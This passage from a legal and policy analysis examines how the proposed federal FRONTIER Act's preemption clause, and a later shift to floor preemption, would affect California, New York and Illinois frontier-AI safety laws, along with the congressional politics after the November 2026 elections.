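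This wording would cover the open-weight developer in Paris more easily than New York's does, since a federal court can count the company's contacts with the whole country. It also fits a lab that works in several states. The Tennessee lab that trains and uses its model in one state might still argue that it isn't covered, because the model must be "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce, and courts usually read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce".

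Section 9(b) contains the preemption. It forbids a state to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- **Transparency about frontier risk.** This covers what a developer discloses, to a state or anyone else, about its catastrophic-risk policies, its test results, or a model's characteristics where they bear on catastrophic risk.
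- **Outside audits and verification.** This covers any assessment by someone other than the developer of how it manages catastrophic risk or complies with rules on the subject, including requirements to register or obtain approval.
- **Incident reporting.** This covers reports to any government about safety or security incidents, and about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

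Section 9(c) preserves four kinds of state authority. States may enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how deployers and users use AI, protect minors from AI-related harm, and set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI. A state may regulate use by deployers and users only if it imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release".

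The table applies this text to the duties in the three state laws, on the reading that its sponsors intend.

| State duty | Would it survive Section 9(b) as introduced? |
|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | No |
| Follow the published framework | Probably not, although following a promise is not itself a disclosure |
| Publish a transparency report | Not the parts about catastrophic risk; basic facts such as release date and languages might survive |
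| Send summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No |
| Register (New York and Illinois) | Probably not |
| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois) | No |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not as a separate rule, but general laws against deception would remain |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes, for the most part |

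New York would lose the most because its act has no whistleblower section, and it would be left with an AI office that has very few duties. California and Illinois would keep their rules against retaliation, though Illinois's monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern might count as a disclosure to an "other person". The June draft would have displaced California's training-data law, but that law mostly falls outside Section 9(b) because the summaries it requires aren't about catastrophic risk.

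State attorneys general would keep one useful power. If a developer published a framework under federal law and then broke the promises in it, a state could still sue under its ordinary law against deceptive business practices. The state might have to show, though, that customers could have been misled.

All of this is less certain because the bill doesn't define "new." The word could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal act takes effect. SB 53 would then remain in force, but states couldn't pass more laws like it. Lawyers would argue over whether Illinois's audit duty is new, because the legislature enacted it in 2026 but it doesn't apply until 2028. "New" could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal act, in which case stricter state rules would be preempted regardless of when they were enacted.

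The sponsors favor the broader reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at state frontier-safety statutes and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. The clause's ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, also supports this reading. But a judge who found the word "new" clear could ignore the summary, which is not part of the statute. Deleting "new" or listing the three state laws in the bill would remove the doubt.

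### Gaps in the federal replacement

For the companies it covers, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several respects. Penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million, while each state's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Loss of control and theft of model weights count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. Under the Act, the company would have to report the near miss at the Virginia data center, which no state law would have required.

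The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state regulator has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. A state that issued such an order would be trying to halt work in other states, which would raise constitutional problems.

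But the bill covers different companies. The state laws use a test of $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal bill defines a "large" developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A young lab that spends heavily but has relatively little revenue would therefore have federal duties but avoid most state ones. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would lose its state framework duty and gain no federal one.

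Section 9's own definition of a developer widens the gap. It includes any entity that builds or owns an AI model, with no computing or revenue threshold, and the three barred areas refer simply to "an AI model". If a state decided that small models trained on genetic data posed a catastrophic risk, it could not require their developers to publish safety tests, and the FRONTIER Act would not require them to either.

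The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It gives large developers a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, but Section 9 has no delayed start and no end date. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, state framework duties could end that day, and the federal one might not begin until March 1, 2028. This would be easy to fix by keeping state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked for that change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

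Oddly, Section 9(b) does not expressly bar the strictest kind of state law. All three areas concern information that a company discloses, lets outsiders check, or reports. They do not include a flat ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, like the one New York dropped in March 2026. They also do not include rules about how to train a model, which are the most vulnerable to the constitutional objections. A developer would argue that such laws conflict with the balance Congress had struck, and courts sometimes find an implied conflict even when a statute has its own preemption clause. The sponsors could have settled in the text whether these laws are preempted, but without that, the result would depend on a judge's view of Congress's purpose.

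### The change to a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that nobody had published the full text.

The rewrite may not be bipartisan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people.

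Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but there appears to have been no revised text, hearing or vote as of early December. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier, on January 1.

How a floor works depends on what a court compares. If it compares only deadlines, New York's 72 hours for incident reports is plainly more protective than the 15 days in the June draft. But a federal rule might combine a longer deadline with a wider definition of an incident, and a developer could argue that it protects people better overall. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Federal medical privacy law is one model. It preserves contrary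 state provisions that are "more stringent", and its regulations define the phrase and apply it provision by provision.

A federal floor would also leave the territorial dispute unresolved. If New York's stricter rules survived, a developer would still need to know whether § 1425 covered its model, and could still object that New York was regulating work in Virginia.

Congress could answer the constitutional part of that objection too, since it can authorize state regulation that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it has to do so unmistakably. In South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke (1984), Alaska required buyers of state-owned timber to process it in Alaska before shipping it out of the state, and argued that Congress had approved by imposing a similar rule on federal timber there. The Supreme Court refused to infer consent from that. A clause providing only that the FRONTIER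 Act does not displace stricter state laws would probably not be enough either. Congress would have to say that states may apply those laws to developers whose work takes place elsewhere.

### Testing development and use against the state verbs

The federal proposals try to have Congress regulate how models are built and leave states to regulate how they are used. New York's act uses the verbs "develop", "deploy" and "operate", which do not fit neatly into those two categories.

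Developing a model is the simplest case. If a company trains a model in Buffalo, the June draft would have let only Congress regulate that work, and Section 9(b) would bar New York from requiring disclosures about the model's catastrophic risks. New York could still apply its zoning, electricity and workplace rules to the data center.

"Deploy" has two meanings, which causes confusion. In laws on hiring or lending, a deployer is usually the business that uses an AI system on people, such as an employer that screens applicants. In the frontier laws, the developer deploys a model by making it available. The June draft left "deployment" to the states. Under the frontier laws' definition, that could have included the transparency report a developer publishes at release, though Trahan's office evidently did not mean it to.

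The FRONTIER Act handles this better, though it never defines "deployer", and its definition of "deploy" would make a company that sells API access a deployer of its own model. The condition in Section 9(c) still forbids states to impose obligations on developers concerning "release", so New York could tell a hospital in Queens how to use a model on patients but could not make the developer file a risk report before selling the hospital access.

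Operating a model is the hardest activity to classify. If an Ohio logistics company's agent changes an order on a computer in Rochester, the company is a user, and New York can apply its computer-crime laws to it. If a student in Ithaca runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, New York can regulate the student. Running the model in New York would not bring its developer under state disclosure rules in either case, which would resolve several of the hardest questions about § 1425.

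A developer that uses its own unreleased model is both developer and user. If 200 of its employees in Manhattan worked with the model on servers in New Jersey, Section 9(b) would bar New York from demanding summaries of the risk. But the condition in Section 9(c) covers development, training, evaluation and release, and not internal use, so New York could perhaps require a human to approve each action before the model controlled machinery in a New York building.

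The company would reply that its staff use the model to test it or to write code for the next one, so the rule regulates evaluation or development. That would often be true of a lab whose models do much of the work of building their successors, and it would then be impossible to separate development from use in some of the most dangerous activity. Trahan's proposed rules on recursive self-improvement suggest that Congress may treat such work as a separate subject.

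Section 9(b) as introduced would let states keep their rules for people and businesses that use frontier models, but it would remove most of their current requirements for the companies that make them. New York's scope clause would remain in the statute, though it would have hardly any duties left to limit.

### Equivalence clauses in the three state laws

Each of the three state laws also has a clause that lets a developer satisfy state duties by complying with a federal rule. This deference is voluntary, and a state can end it.

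California's clause deferring to federal rules is in the incident-reporting section of SB 53. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.

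A developer that wants to rely on the designated rule declares this to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard then violates the California act, so the state's attorney general could sue over a late report to a federal agency. If the federal rule later weakens, the office must revoke the designation.

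California's clause, like New York's, covers only incident reporting, so it does not affect California's framework or transparency duties. A developer that reported every incident to the federal government under an equivalent rule would still have to publish a framework for New York, register with the state and send it summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Illinois goes further and lets an equivalent federal rule stand in for the whole act, but only if that rule includes audits equivalent to Illinois's own.

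No federal rule meets any of these conditions today. Congress has enacted no frontier-safety law, and no federal agency requires developers to publish frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California accepts guidance documents, so a federal agency could in principle meet the state's test by publishing detailed, nonbinding standards for reporting incidents.

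The FRONTIER Act might qualify for deference in some states and not in others. Its broad definition of an incident would help it qualify in every state. A federal reporting deadline of 15 days would match California's, but New York could hardly treat it as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline.

In Illinois, the dispute would be over what auditors examine. The federal bill requires a yearly audit of whether a company complies with its own framework. Illinois's auditors also check transparency reports, internal-use summaries and compliance with the ban on false statements. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, the federal bill would also require a licensed organization to review whether their safeguards are adequate, which Illinois auditors do not have to decide. Illinois could reasonably accept the two federal checks together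 for the largest developers but reject the compliance audit alone for the rest.

These clauses would hardly matter if Congress passed a ceiling, because the state duties would be gone. They would be most useful under a floor, where state and federal rules would both apply and a single filing could satisfy them.

### Arguments for a ceiling, a floor and no preemption

The White House and most of the technology industry want federal rules to set a ceiling on state rules. The sponsors described the July bill as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for concentrating oversight on a handful of companies under one federal standard. Kevin Frazier makes the best argument for this position, which is that a state that changes how a company trains a model also changes the model for people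 who can't vote in that state.

That argument is much stronger for rules on building and testing models than for rules on paperwork. It is also weaker while state laws are as similar as they are now. Supporters of a federal ceiling answer that the laws may not stay similar. Andy Jung of TechFreedom told a panel in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

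The main objection to a ceiling is that it makes everyone depend on one regulator and one legislature. The federal office that would run the FRONTIER Act does not exist yet, and Congress, which has taken years to consider its first frontier law, might be just as slow to amend it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, made a similar point on December 1 about the June draft's three-year ban, which he called "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. His objection applies more strongly to Section 9 of the July bill, which has no expiry date.

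Trahan's rewrite represents the case for a federal minimum, which would protect people in Texas, a state with no frontier law, while letting Illinois keep its audits. Alan Butler of EPIC takes a similar position. He thinks a federal law as strong as the best state laws could become a common standard without a broad ban on state laws, with courts resolving direct conflicts as usual. However, companies could not count on uniform rules. It is doubtful that the industry would support a bill that leaves stricter state rules in place, and without its support Republican votes would be harder to find.

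Other state officials, including the 26 attorneys general who wrote to congressional leaders in September, want no preemption at all. In practice, their position differs from a federal floor mostly in litigation. A floor displaces weaker state rules, but a company that meets the stricter federal rule will usually satisfy those anyway. However, a preemption clause of any kind gives companies something to cite in court, and judges might not agree with a state about which laws are "more protective".

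In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and enforce the federal duties. Texas's attorney general, who can't sue under any of the three state laws, could then act against a company that broke its framework. The 47 states without a frontier law would gain power even under a federal ceiling. California, New York and Illinois would give up writing the rules but gain higher penalties and a reach that doesn't depend on proving a local link.

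### The new Democratic majorities

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone of New Jersey is positioned to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for the FRONTIER Act.

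This makes a ceiling unlikely and helps explain why Trahan changed her bill. She had met resistance in her own party since June. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats took the House, the party's AI framework would probably become the main vehicle for federal rules. Some rival proposals are to the left of both Trahan's bill and the party framework. Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter approved by Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has published an outline but has not introduced a bill.

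A federal floor, which would let states add their own rules, could pass the House without Republican votes but could not become law without them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who has demanded one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes, could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

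Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued before the election that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise even with the whole federal government involved. The election result makes this clearer, because each side can now block the other's version.

The number of states with a frontier law may grow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. The White House has sometimes kept such laws from passing without preempting them. In February 2026 it wrote to a Republican leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's frontier bill was "unfixable", and the bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent. The White House has much less influence over legislatures that Democrats control, and each new state law would give another attorney general and another agency a reason to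 oppose a federal ceiling.
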